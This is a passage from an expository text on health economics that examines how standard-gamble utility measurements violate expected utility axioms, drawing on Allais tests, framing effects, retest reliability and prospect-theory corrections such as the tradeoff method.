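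The person has said that $100 is exactly as good as a 60% chance of $200, and also that the 60% chance is better than $100. No ranking could contain both judgements, whether or not it satisfied independence or continuity, so it is hard to blame any one axiom. The answers violate procedure invariance, the assumption that a person has the same preferences whichever method the interviewer uses to find them.

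### Taking away the sure option

A standard gamble includes one option without risk, whereas both options in a risk–risk question carry a risk. For example, one treatment might give a 90% chance of stable disease and a 10% chance of death, while the other gives a chance p of full health and a chance 1 − p of death. If stable disease has a utility of 0.80, the first treatment is worth 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, so the respondent should be indifferent when p is 72%. If she is instead indifferent at 63%, the implied utility of stable disease is 0.63/0.9 = 0.70.

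People who satisfy the axioms would give the same utilities in standard gamble and risk-risk questions. Dolan, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities*, found that standard gamble utilities were substantially higher, which means that people accepted more risk when both options were risky than when one was certain.

This is what we would expect from someone who values certainty for its own sake, because neither option in a risk–risk question is certain. Dolan and colleagues also considered two other explanations. People may favour whichever option leaves them as they are, and only the standard gamble clearly has one. Risk–risk questions are also harder, since the respondent has to compare two sets of odds at once. But difficulty alone could explain the result only if it pushed answers in one direction as well as making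 them less accurate.

### The Allais test with years of life

In 1953, Maurice Allais proposed a pair of choices that tests independence without asking for any indifference probability. Oliver (2003) adapted it in *A quantitative and qualitative test of the Allais paradox using health outcomes* for 38 staff of a health-related organisation in London. They imagined having an illness that would kill them almost immediately without treatment, and rated two treatments in each of two problems.

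| | Treatment | 18 years in full health | 12 years in full health | Immediate death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | A | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| | B | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Problem 2 | C | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| | D | 0% | 11% | 89% |

If death has a utility of 0, a person who follows expected utility theory prefers A to B when

0.10 × u(18 years) + 0.89 × u(12 years) > u(12 years).

Subtracting 0.89 × u(12 years) from both sides leaves 0.10 × u(18 years) > 0.11 × u(12 years), which is also the condition for preferring C to D. Anyone who prefers A should therefore prefer C, and anyone who prefers B should prefer D.

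Fourteen people preferred A and C, and four preferred B and D. Another 14 preferred B and C, the violation Allais predicted, and three preferred A and D. The other three were indifferent in one problem but not in the other. In total, 20 of the 38 people violated independence, 17 of them with strict preferences in both problems.

Some of these violations are probably slips. Everyone had already seen the second problem as a practice question, and 12 of the 38 changed their answer when it came up again. With answers this unsteady, quite a few people would look inconsistent even if they all satisfied independence on average. But if people slip equally often in both problems, the slips should produce B and C about as often as A and D. If the two patterns were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as the observed 14 to 3 would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The direction of the violations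 is therefore better evidence against independence than their number.

The participants also wrote down their reasons. In the first problem, some who preferred B wrote that a 1% risk of death was too high to accept for a 10% chance of six more years, and others wrote that a guaranteed good result mattered more than anything else. In the second, several of the same people considered 10% and 11% practically the same, so they chose the longer life. The extra risk of death was one percentage point in both problems, but they gave it far more weight in the first.

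Oliver's drawings of the treatments made the shared 89% easy to see, so people probably didn't miss it. He regards their reasons as different rather than inconsistent. That may be a fair defence of the people, but the interviewer still needs the value of 12 years to stay the same when the odds around it change.

### Deaths per hundred and deaths per thousand

In *Biased risk perception in health state utility measurement*, Abellán Perpiñán, Martínez Pérez and Pinto Prades changed only how they wrote the odds. They gave standard gambles to 200 economics students at the University of Murcia. Half saw the chances of success and death as numbers of people out of 100, and the other half as numbers out of 1,000. All the students practised at home first, and a computer showed the odds with rows of human figures.

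| Health state for the rest of life | Average utility, per 100 | Average utility, per 1,000 | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some problems with walking and self-care | 0.790 | 0.902 | 0.069 to 0.155 |
| Some problems with usual activities, moderate pain and anxiety | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.046 to 0.125 |
| All of the above | 0.575 | 0.673 | 0.028 to 0.163 |
| All of the above, and unable to wash or dress | 0.393 | 0.481 | 0.017 to 0.169 |

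For the state in the top row, students who saw numbers out of 100 accepted 21 deaths on average, while those who saw numbers out of 1,000 accepted 98, not the equivalent 210. A cure that lasted ten years would be worth 2.1 quality-adjusted life years based on the first group's answers and just under one based on the second's.

Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call the numerator effect, in which people focus on the number of deaths and neglect the number it is out of. They cite a 1997 experiment by Yamagishi in which people thought a disease with 1,286 deaths per 10,000 was more dangerous than one with 24.14 deaths per 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. The numerator effect alone wouldn't explain the gap in Murcia, because the number of people cured also looks ten times as large. The researchers therefore also assume that people give more weight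 to losses than to gains of the same size, so the larger number of deaths matters more than the larger number of cures.

The scale out of 1,000 has finer steps, so cautious people can accept a risk smaller than one in 100. This might explain a little of the gap in the top two rows, but it can't explain the gap of 0.088 in the bottom row, where the typical student accepted a risk of around 50% or more. Each student saw only one format, so differences between the two groups could also have contributed to the gaps. All four gaps come from the same two groups, so they aren't four separate confirmations.

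The axioms apply to lotteries regardless of how the probabilities are written, and 21 deaths in 100 is the same lottery as 210 in 1,000. Before an interviewer can use the axioms at all, he needs the extra assumption that people's preferences don't depend on how a lottery is described.

### Which option the respondent starts with

The wording of a question can also suggest that the respondent already has one of the options. Standard gambles usually start with her in a certain state of health and then offer a risky alternative. Certainty-equivalence questions often start with her holding a gamble and then ask what she would accept for it.

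Morrison argues that this difference explains much of the inconsistency. Economists had already found that people usually demand more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, which they call the endowment effect. If the same is true of gambles, a person who starts with the sure outcome will want better odds before she gives it up, and her utility for it will come out too high. A person who starts with the gamble will want a larger sure amount in exchange, as Hershey and Schoemaker found. In a chained gamble, a person is asked to give up a sure outcome several times, so the bias builds up with each step, as it appeared to do in the road-injury survey.

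There is strong evidence that a general dislike of gambling, the obvious alternative, is not the whole explanation. Morrison points out that such a dislike would make people cautious whichever way the interviewer asked, but Hershey and Schoemaker's respondents were on average risk-seeking when they had to name a sure amount first.

The case for the endowment effect is weaker. Hershey and Schoemaker rejected it because the effects they saw had neither the size nor the pattern they expected from it. Morrison replies that all 16 of their comparisons go in the direction an endowment effect would produce. But many other biases could produce the same direction, and neither the mirrored questions nor the road-injury survey changed the starting point while keeping everything else the same. An experimenter could do that by describing the same two treatments twice, once with each as the treatment the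 patient is already receiving.

If Morrison is right, the chained gambles are less clear evidence against independence. The respondent might satisfy independence for any one starting point and still contradict herself, because each question changes her starting point. Either way, the interviewer can't substitute her answer to one gamble into another.

### Asking again a few weeks later

The simplest check is to repeat the whole interview. In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, a study in Lebanon, interviewers repeated the standard gambles with 21 randomly chosen respondents after three to four weeks. This gave 168 pairs of values, or eight per person.

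The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if every value is the same in both interviews and close to 0 if the second set of values is unrelated to the first. The result was 0.667, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.75. The average value differed by only 0.009 between the two interviews, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.04.

The correlation probably makes individual answers look more stable than they were. The 168 pairs mix better and worse health states, and almost anyone will value a mild problem above a severe one on both occasions. That produces a good deal of agreement even if respondents have no lasting differences in their views. The interval is probably too narrow, because eight values from one person carry less information than eight values from different people. Six of the 21 respondents also changed their minds about which of two very bad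 states was the worst.

Looking at one health state at a time is a stricter test. In *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*, 83 young people answered standard gambles about two states and then repeated the survey. The researchers used Kendall's tau-a, which is the share of all pairs of respondents whose values kept the same order on both occasions, minus the share whose order reversed. It was 0.37 for one state and 0.25 for the other. If no two respondents gave the same value, about 69% and 63% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

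Tau-a counts tied pairs as neither agreement nor disagreement, and standard gambles produce many ties, so the young people may have been more consistent than these figures suggest. Their answers were about as unstable with the other methods, with tau-a ranging from 0.20 to 0.40 for a rating scale and from 0.22 to 0.38 for the time trade-off.

### Steady averages and unsteady people

Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, provide a useful comparison from outside health, with much larger samples, though they studied attitudes to uncertain probabilities rather than utilities. In one task, 268 adults in Britain and the United States considered a gamble in which the chance of winning $100 was somewhere between 30% and 70%, and had to find a precise chance of winning $100 that they thought equally good. The answer is a probability,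 as in a standard gamble. The participants repeated the task nine days later.

The average answer was 45.0% the first time and 44.3% nine days later, but the correlation between people's two answers was only 0.20 (interval 0.08 to 0.31), so a person's first answer was almost no help in predicting the second. When the same people named a sure sum of money instead, the correlation was 0.56 (interval 0.46 to 0.63).

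In a later experiment with different people, Zhu and colleagues asked each question seven times with different ranges of probability, then averaged each person's answers. The correlations rose to between 0.50 and 0.61 for probabilities and between 0.61 and 0.75 for sure amounts. If each answer were a fixed preference plus a separate random error, a standard formula predicts that averaging k answers raises a correlation of r to

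kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

With seven answers, 0.56 should become about 0.90. The observed figures are well below that, even though people's seven answers agreed closely on any one day. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people and different questions. Still, it suggests that something, such as a mood or a way of reading the task, affects people's answers for a whole session but is gone nine days later. Asking more questions on the same day would not remove that effect.

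A survey of health values also found that group averages were more stable than individual answers. Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, asked 220 people in Germany to rate the importance of nine aspects of health and wellbeing, with no gambles, and repeated the survey two weeks later. Only 42% put the same aspect first both times. In one task, people placed either death or the worst possible state, whichever they preferred, on a scale that set the distance between good and bad health. The intraclass correlation for these placements was 0.12, with an interval of −0.015 to 0.25. Yet the average utility losses for the different health problems changed by only 0.004 on average.

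People were much more consistent when asked to make a simple choice. When Moolla and colleagues asked whether the worst state was better or worse than being dead, about 83% gave the same answer both times. Many people seem to know which of two things they prefer without having a definite number for how much they prefer it.

Averages are steady because errors in opposite directions cancel. If each person's answer is off by about 0.15 in a random direction, the average of 220 people is off by only about 0.01. Unsteady individual answers are therefore a minor problem for a public body that needs one number for a whole population.

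These changes in a person's answers are a serious problem for a doctor advising one patient. Suppose utilities for some state vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the intraclass correlation is 0.667, as in Lebanon. The difference between one person's two answers then has a standard deviation of about 0.20. In the earlier cancer drug example, if the value of stable disease fell by that much, from 0.80 to 0.60, the chance of success a patient should demand would fall from 78% to 22%.

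An average utility can also stay the same from one survey to the next and still be wrong. Stating the risk as a number out of 1,000 seems to raise utilities across a whole group, so averaging doesn't remove the error, and a second survey in the same format would presumably reproduce it. Test–retest figures measure only the errors that change between interviews, so they can't detect a bias that repeats.

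### Which assumptions fail

The Allais test gives the most direct evidence against independence. Chained gambles are also evidence against it, unless the change of starting point explains the results. The gap between probability and certainty equivalents is evidence against procedure invariance, and the gap between answers to risks described as deaths per 100 and per 1,000 is evidence against description invariance. Utilities may be higher in the standard gamble than in risk–risk questions because independence fails or because people are attached to the sure option. Changes over time violate none of the four axioms, which concern preferences at a single moment, but they weaken the case for using last month's answer to make today's decision.

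These inconsistencies do little to undermine the continuity axiom. When a respondent's answer to a chained gamble contradicts her direct answer, she has usually named an indifference point both times, so she has given two utilities for the same state. If continuity had failed, she would have had no indifference point to name, and the state would have no utility.

Some of the results fit the earlier respondent, who violates continuity because her preferences jump at certainty. She puts 5% of the weight on the best outcome, 10% on the worst and 85% on expected utility. Suppose 18 years is worth 1 to her, 12 years 0.8 and death 0. In the Allais problems, she prefers B (0.80) to A (0.74), and she prefers C (about 0.135) to D (about 0.115), as Allais predicted. But a person who gradually exaggerates small probabilities can make the same choices without any jump, so we can't use the Allais test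 to determine whether continuity holds.

Chained gambles are more informative, because a jump at certainty predicts a difference in the wrong direction. Suppose a respondent's true utilities for two states are 0.80 and 0.60. With the jump, she reports 0.882 and 0.647 when asked directly. If the worse state replaces death as the worst outcome, she is indifferent at a 52.9% chance of full health, and the chained utility of the better state is 0.529 + 0.471 × 0.647 = 0.834. That is below her direct answer of 0.882, whereas Oliver and Morrison both found chained values above the direct ones. Some people may have a jump at certainty, but it can't be the main reason chained gambles disagree with direct ones.

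The completeness axiom is harder to defend. A respondent who can't choose between stable disease and the gamble at any chance from 75% to 85% might say 77% in one interview and 84% in the next without changing her mind. Retest figures look the same whether people have a definite utility and report it carelessly or have only a range and pick a number from it. An interviewer could tell these apart by repeating the question and allowing "can't choose" as an answer. If both of the respondent's numbers fall inside the range where she declines to choose, her standard gamble answers are more precise than her preferences.

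## Can distorted answers be avoided or corrected?

Suppose a respondent accepts at most a 10% risk of death to be cured. The interviewer records a utility of 0.90 for her illness, even if she was cautious only because she gives small risks disproportionate weight. Researchers have tried to solve this problem either by asking questions in which the distortion cancels out or by estimating its size and removing it from the answer afterwards. Both approaches need a model of the distortion, and researchers usually take it from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose under risk.

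In prospect theory, probability weighting means making choices as if the stated probabilities were larger or smaller. Loss aversion, also part of the theory, means judging outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and giving losses more weight than gains of the same size.

### When 90% counts as 71%

Let w(p) be the weight a person gives to a stated probability p. If full health has a utility of 1 and death 0, she values the gamble in a standard gamble at

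w(p) × 1 + [1 − w(p)] × 0 = w(p).

If she finds the gamble as good as stable disease, then stable disease has a utility of w(p). The interviewer writes down p.

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for the weights:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

The weights equal the stated probabilities when γ is 1. When γ is below 1, the person gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The estimated γ for gains was 0.61, which gives the following weights.

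| Answer in the standard gamble | Utility it implies |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 |

The recorded utility is too high for most illnesses and too low for the very worst ones. The error changes direction at a probability of about one third, which people on average weight correctly, according to Wakker and Deneffe.

These weights rise smoothly from 0 to 1, so every utility between 0 and 1 matches exactly one probability. The respondent therefore has an indifference point, and nothing in her answer would make an interviewer suspicious. She satisfies continuity but violates independence. The respondent with a jump at certainty, by contrast, had no indifference point for some outcomes.

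### Giving up the sure option

Loss aversion works differently. Suppose the respondent treats stable disease, the sure option, as something she already has. If its utility is u, a cure is a gain of 1 − u and death is a loss of u. Suppose she also gives losses λ times the weight of gains. Leaving probability weighting aside, she is indifferent when

p(1 − u) = λ(1 − p)u, so u = p / [p + λ(1 − p)].

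With λ = 2, an answer of 0.90 implies a utility of 0.82, and an answer of 0.80 implies 0.67. Loss aversion of this kind makes every recorded utility too high, including those of the worst states.

Probability weighting and loss aversion also predict different inconsistencies between equivalent questions. In Oliver's interviews, the direct questions, with death as the worst outcome, gave values of 0.75 for 10 years of life and 0.90 for 20 years. When 10 years replaced death as the worst outcome, the value of 20 years (its "chained" value) rose to 0.96. If Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights had produced the same two direct answers, the chained value would be about 0.83, below the direct value. With loss aversion (λ = 2) and no weighting, it would be about 0.93, which is a rise, as observed, but a smaller one.

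Probability weighting also can't explain the mismatch between probability and certainty equivalents that Hershey and Schoemaker found. Each pair of questions used the same probability, so whatever weight a person gave it, her two answers should have matched.

Loss aversion can explain the mismatch if the reference point moves, as in Morrison's account. Suppose a person values money in proportion to its amount and weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2). Offered $100 for certain, she treats it as hers and demands a two-thirds chance of $200 before she will risk it. If the interviewer then asks what sure sum is as good as a two-thirds chance of $200, she has no fixed sum to feel she is losing, so she names $133.

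Some researchers claim that loss aversion depends on context and disappears when the stakes are small. Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory’s loss aversion is robust to stake size*, reply that the critics' method can confuse loss aversion with other parts of prospect theory, including probability weighting. The stakes in a standard gamble are large, so the objection about small stakes matters less here than where the reference point lies.

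### A question in which the probability cancels

Wakker and Deneffe designed the tradeoff method so that the interviewer does not need to know how a person weights a probability. The method finds equal steps of utility by comparing pairs of lotteries with the same probability.

In the main experiment, people imagined having symptoms that could come from either of two diseases, one worse than the other. They had to choose an operation before anyone could tell which disease they had. With the common operation, they would live five more years if they had the worse disease and six if they had the milder one. With the new operation, they would live only two more years with the worse disease but Y more years with the milder one. Each person named the Y that made the two operations equally good, and the average answer was 11.3 years.

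In the next question, the person's own previous answer replaced the six years, and everything else stayed the same. The average answer was 17.0 years.

We can treat these averages as one person's answers. Let p be the chance of the milder disease. Under expected utility theory, her first answer means that

p × u(11.3) + (1 − p) × u(2) = p × u(6) + (1 − p) × u(5).

Rearranging gives

p[u(11.3) − u(6)] = (1 − p)[u(5) − u(2)].

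Her second answer gives

p[u(17.0) − u(11.3)] = (1 − p)[u(5) − u(2)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal too. Dividing both by p leaves

u(17.0) − u(11.3) = u(11.3) − u(6).

The step from 6 to 11.3 years is worth as much to her as the step from 11.3 to 17.0, because each makes up for losing three years of life if she turns out to have the worse disease. Two more questions gave averages of 23.1 and 31.5 years. If we set the utility of 6 years at 0 and of 31.5 years at 1, then 11.3, 17.0 and 23.1 years have utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

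The value of p made no difference, provided it was above zero and stayed the same. If the person replaces p with a weight s and 1 − p with 1 − s, s cancels in the same way. Prospect theory allows the weight to depend on which outcome is better, so the sequence starts at six years rather than four. Every lottery in the series then gives more years for the milder disease, which keeps s the same. The outcomes must also be all gains or all losses to her, because people may weight the probabilities of gains and losses differently.

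The interviewer doesn't have to state a probability. Wakker and Deneffe told people only that about 66% of older patients with these symptoms had the worse disease, and that the figure was probably lower for people their age. They suggest a word such as "probably" would also work, if the person takes it to mean the same thing every time.

### How far the standard gamble was off

Wakker and Deneffe ran a life-duration experiment with 54 students and medical residents and kept the answers of 41. Twenty of them also answered standard gambles. The sure outcome was a lifespan from the person's own tradeoff answers, and the gamble gave either the longest lifespan in that series or six years, so nobody had to risk immediate death. In a second experiment, which used investments, Wakker and Deneffe kept the answers of 36 of 42 people.

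The table compares the average answers with two predictions, one based only on Tversky and Kahneman's weights and the other only on loss aversion with λ = 2.

| Utility from the tradeoff method | Standard gamble, years of life | Standard gamble, money | Predicted by weighting alone | Predicted by loss aversion alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.535 | 0.358 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.698 | 0.563 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
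| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.793 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

All six averages are significantly above the tradeoff utilities. Fourteen of the 20 people in the life-duration experiment gave answers that were too high at all three points, and nobody gave answers that were too low, or exactly right, at all three.

Probability weighting predicts an answer below 0.25 in the top row, but the average answer was more than twice that. Loss aversion comes much closer for years of life, and a λ of about 1.3 would fit the money answers well. Wakker and Deneffe suggest combining probability weighting with a different effect: people pay more attention to whatever they have to state in their answer, so someone who must name a probability dwells on the risk. Their experiment can't separate this effect from loss aversion, because the sure outcome was always fixed and people always had to name the probability.

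People were more cautious in standard gambles about years of life than in those about money. Under expected utility theory, this would mean that utility levels off faster for years than for money. But the utility curves measured with the tradeoff method had nearly the same shape for both. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that people value extra years much as they value extra money, and that the greater caution about years comes from how people respond to risk.

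This interpretation assumes that the tradeoff answers are the accurate ones, but they have weaknesses too. Each answer feeds into the next question, so errors build up. If the errors are independent and equally large, the ninth value in a series has three times the error of the first. Sixteen people across the two experiments added the same amount at every step, which could mean that their utility is linear or that they took a shortcut instead of thinking about each answer. Everyone answered the tradeoff questions first and the standard gambles last, so practice or tiredness could have contributed to the gap.

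An interviewer can catch some of these errors by repeating the series with a different sacrifice, such as two years of life instead of three. If the interviewer chooses the new sacrifice so that the first step is the same as before, a person who satisfies expected utility theory will give the same sequence.

### When no outcome restores the balance

Wakker and Deneffe dropped four people from the life-duration experiment because no answer to the last question made them indifferent. The question allowed any lifespan up to 100 years, but for these four even 100 years was apparently not enough to make up for losing three years with the worse disease.

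The continuity axiom guarantees that some probability will make a person indifferent between the two options in a standard gamble. The tradeoff method instead needs an outcome that makes the person indifferent, and no axiom about probabilities can guarantee that one exists. Wakker and Deneffe call this requirement a richness condition, and concede that requiring a rich supply of probabilities, as the standard gamble does, seems more convenient. An interviewer can always offer 83% instead of 82%, but can't always find a slightly milder illness to offer. The tradeoff method therefore suits years of life and money much better than described health states.

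The four people may have satisfied every axiom of expected utility theory. Someone who cares little about living beyond 90 will reach a point where extra years add too little value for her to complete the remaining steps. Dropping such people still affects the results, because they gave the highest answers. When Wakker and Deneffe also removed the four lowest series to restore the balance, the average final lifespan rose from 31.5 to 33.05 years.

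This method would also have trouble with the woman who puts survival before everything else. If the sacrifice in each question were a slightly higher chance of death, no improvement in her hay fever could make up for it, so there would be no first step to measure. If the sacrifice were a worse case of asthma, the method could measure how she ranks the illnesses she would survive, but it couldn't place death on the same scale.

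### Comparing one gamble with another

A simpler change is to keep the standard gamble but remove the sure option. In *Lottery Equivalents*, McCord and de Neufville (1986) criticised the usual methods because the utilities depend on the probabilities the interviewer uses, errors carry over from one chained answer to the next, and the range and reference point keep changing. Their method compares lotteries only with other lotteries and doesn't chain the answers. The risk–risk questions that Dolan and colleagues tested have the same form.

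Taking away the sure option removes the effect of a special liking for certainty, but probability weighting can still affect the answer. Wakker and Deneffe say that lottery equivalents reduce the distortion without removing it, but with Tversky and Kahneman's weights the error can be just as large in the opposite direction. With those weights, someone for whom stable disease is truly worth 0.71 would say 0.90 in a standard gamble. Suppose she instead chooses between a 50% chance of stable disease and a chance p of full health, with death otherwise in both cases. She would be indifferent when p is about 26.5%, and the interviewer would record 0.265/0.50 = 0.53. If the chance of stable disease were 75%, he would record 0.62. The method would be exact only if her weights were proportional to the stated probabilities.

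*Equal Tails* proposes another repair, making all the lotteries in a comparison cover the same range of outcomes. In a standard gamble, the interviewer could add the same chances of full health and death to both options, as in the earlier test for a jump at certainty. The shared chances keep the comparison away from probabilities near 0 and 1, where the weights change fastest. The respondent who says 0.90 in an ordinary standard gamble would say about 0.80 if both options included a 10% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. With 25% of each she would say 0.75, close to her true 0.71. *Equal Tails* reports an experiment in which this kind of change made both certainty equivalents and lottery equivalents agree with the tradeoff method.

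### Taking the distortion out afterwards

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed a formula for correcting answers to standard gambles, which can be applied after a survey is finished. They accept expected utility theory as a guide to good decisions but not as a description of how people answer questions. They therefore recommend using prospect theory to work out the utility behind an answer, then using that utility to calculate the best decision. In their experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between probability equivalents and certainty equivalents.

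The correction for a standard gamble combines the two distortions:

u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)].

Here w⁺ gives the weights for gains and w⁻ the weights for losses. The formula comes from replacing the probabilities in the earlier equation for loss aversion with these weights.

In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) tested whether such a correction could make the standard gamble agree with the time trade-off, in which people give up years of life for better health. The 99 participants, business students in Rotterdam, imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live, and valued three health states by both methods. They then answered a long series of other questions, including tradeoff questions, which the researchers used to measure each student's weights, loss aversion and utility for years of life.

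| Health state | Standard gamble, before and after | Time trade-off, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight problems with walking and usual activities | 0.750 → 0.506 | 0.665 → 0.492 | 0.085 → 0.014 |
| Moderate problems with walking, slight pain, slight problems with usual activities | 0.706 → 0.456 | 0.605 → 0.442 | 0.101 → 0.014 |
| Severe pain and problems with walking, self-care and usual activities | 0.518 → 0.319 | 0.390 → 0.279 | 0.128 → 0.039 |

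After correction, none of the gaps was statistically significant. Both distortions had contributed a good deal to the gaps. For the mildest state, correcting only for loss aversion lowered the standard gamble value to 0.630, and correcting only for probability weighting lowered it to 0.643.

The correction would raise the value of curing the mildest state for ten years from 2.5 to 4.9 quality-adjusted life years, and lower the value of keeping someone alive in that state for ten years from 7.5 to 5.1. A health service that adopted the corrected values would shift money from treatments that prolong life in poor health to treatments that improve health.

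But the agreement between the two methods doesn't prove that the corrected values are right. A value of 0.506 means that slight problems with walking and daily activities take away nearly half the value of life, which is hard to believe. The Dutch public's value for the same state is 0.876. Lipman and colleagues acknowledge that the correction moved their results further from that figure, though the students, who were answering unfamiliar questions, had given low values even before the correction. Both corrections use the same estimate of loss aversion, so if it were too high, both sets of values would be too low.

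The results also depended on how the researchers drew the weighting curve. In the main analysis, they measured each student's weights at five probabilities and joined the points with straight lines. When they fitted Tversky and Kahneman's formula to the same data, the standard gamble value for the mildest state fell only to 0.598, and the two methods still differed significantly for all three states.

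Using one standard correction for everybody would take much less time than measuring each person, but it would be wrong for many people. Each session in Rotterdam took about 55 minutes. For gains, 41 of the 97 students in the analysis had weights that curved the opposite way from the usual pattern. The middle half of the students had values of λ from 1.00 to 3.52.

The correction also needs the right reference point. Lipman and colleagues assumed that people start from the impaired health state, and they say the formula holds only under that assumption. Some people may start from full health instead. For them, stable disease and death are both losses, so λ multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels. The table shows what an answer of 0.90 would mean under several sets of assumptions.

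| Assumptions about the respondent | Corrected utility |
|---|---|
| No weighting and no loss aversion | 0.90 |
| Starts from the sure state, λ = 2, no weighting | 0.82 |
| Starts from the sure state, λ = 2, median weights in Rotterdam | 0.77 |
| Starts from the sure state, λ = 2, γ = 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Starts from full health, any λ, no weighting | 0.90 |
| Starts from full health, any λ, γ = 0.61 | 0.81 |

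*Searching for the Reference Point* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2020) reports an experiment with payoffs of up to a week's salary. Most people judged gains and losses from either the status quo or a security level, which is the best of the options' worst possible outcomes. In a standard gamble, the security level is the sure state, because the gamble's worst outcome is death. This is some evidence for the assumption behind the correction. But the status quo for a healthy member of the public is good health, which supports the alternative. An interviewer can't tell from an answer of "90%" which reference point the respondent used.

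### Bias or preference?

Even if we knew someone's probability weights exactly, we would still have to decide whether to correct for them. Suppose a respondent in a standard gamble would risk death to avoid stable disease only if the chance of full health were at least 90%, and that her answer reflects probability weighting with γ = 0.61. Her corrected utility for stable disease is 0.71. A doctor who relied on that number would recommend an operation with an 85% chance of full health and a 15% chance of death, although her answer implies that she would refuse it.

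The uncorrected number also leads to advice she would reject. Suppose she must choose between a 50% chance of stable disease and a 40% chance of full health, with death otherwise in both cases. With a utility of 0.90, stable disease has the higher expected utility, 0.45 to 0.40, but with her weights she prefers the chance of full health. Refusing the operation requires a utility of at least 0.85, while choosing the chance of full health here requires a utility of at most 0.80. No utility fits both choices, so the doctor has to go against one of them or ask her to think again.

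Wakker and Deneffe think an analyst who advises a client should point out the inconsistencies and let the client resolve them. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend corrected utilities when this isn't possible, as in a large survey. Lipman and colleagues correct for loss aversion because two methods that are supposed to measure the same thing disagree, and they avoid calling it irrational.

The case for correcting an answer is strongest when the question causes the distortion. If a respondent treats stable disease as hers only because the interviewer mentioned it first, her reluctance to give it up is weak evidence of how bad the disease is. The case is weaker when a respondent understands the odds and still cares more about removing the last 1% of risk than about reducing it from 50% to 49%, because she may not consider that preference a mistake.

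One way to find out whether distorted answers can be corrected is to show people the axioms they have violated. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this in 2022 and found that people who endorsed an axiom and then violated it were much more likely to change their choices than to give up the axiom. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) puts the ratio at nearly four to one, though a 2024 version put it at almost three to one. Humphrey and Kruse instead gave people arguments about their particular choices, and many kept the choices that violated the axiom.

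Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the axioms look too attractive. The earlier experiment mixed the axioms with deliberately implausible rules, called them "decision rules" and told people when their choices violated them. It also let people revise their answers only if they had endorsed an axiom and then violated it. In the new experiment, 237 people, mostly students in Bonn, first decided whether they wanted each of four axioms, now called "choice assistants", to choose for them. They then made 20 choices between lotteries for real money. Finally, they saw their choices next to each axiom and could change the choices or their decision about the axiom.

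The four axioms were:

- Dominance: choose a lottery that is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, and likelier for some amount.
- Transitivity: the same axiom as in expected utility theory.
- Consistency: treat two lotteries alike if they give the same payoffs with the same probabilities.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries share a payoff with the same probability, changing that shared payoff shouldn't change your preference.

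Herweg and colleagues called a violation of an axiom a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and changed her choices to fit it, and intentional if she kept violating the axiom and didn't endorse it. About 70% of the clear violations were intentional by these definitions, but the share depended heavily on the axiom and on who was counted.

| Axiom | Endorsed it at the start | Clear violations that were intentional | Same share, only among those who endorsed it at the start |
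|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 91% | 63% |

The last column comes closest to showing whether people correct choices that break axioms they accept. They mostly do for dominance, but for the other three axioms, the split between mistakes and intentional violations was not statistically distinguishable from even.

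The 70% figure probably overstates how many people reject the axioms on reflection. Someone who turned down a choice assistant, violated the axiom and then changed nothing counts as an intentional violator, even if she was just tired. She counts as mistaken only if she changed her choices. Herweg and colleagues considered fatigue, and point out that 29% of the intentional violators had changed their minds about the axiom, compared with 3% of those who made mistakes. That shows some intentional violators were paying attention, but most had not changed their view of the axiom. A person might also turn down a choice assistant because she would rather choose for herself, even though she agrees with the axiom.

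Whether people violate dominance can depend on how the lotteries are displayed. In one problem, the first lottery paid €30 with a 20% chance and €9 with a 42% chance. The second was the same except that the chance of €9 was only 38%, so the first was better. But the display matched payoffs to the numbers a computer might draw, and for some numbers the better lottery paid nothing while the other paid €30. Someone who wanted to avoid regret could therefore pick the worse one. In two problems of this kind, 52% of people violated dominance at least once. None of another 112 people did so when they saw the same problems with each lottery's payoffs listed in order. This makes the violations hard to defend as preferences about money and risk.

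Branch independence is the most relevant of the four axioms for standard gambles, because it is the part of independence that the Allais problems test. It was also the least popular, and the one people were most willing to violate on purpose. A researcher who corrects answers for probability weighting therefore imposes a rule that many people decline to adopt when they see it stated. But Herweg and colleagues cite several studies in which people reconsidered their earlier choices, without anyone teaching them the axioms, and generally moved closer to expected utility theory.

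Continuity was not among the four axioms, because Herweg and colleagues used only axioms that people can violate in simple choices between two lotteries, and no finite set of such choices can violate continuity. So their results can't show whether a woman who refuses every risk of death would change her mind after seeing the axiom.

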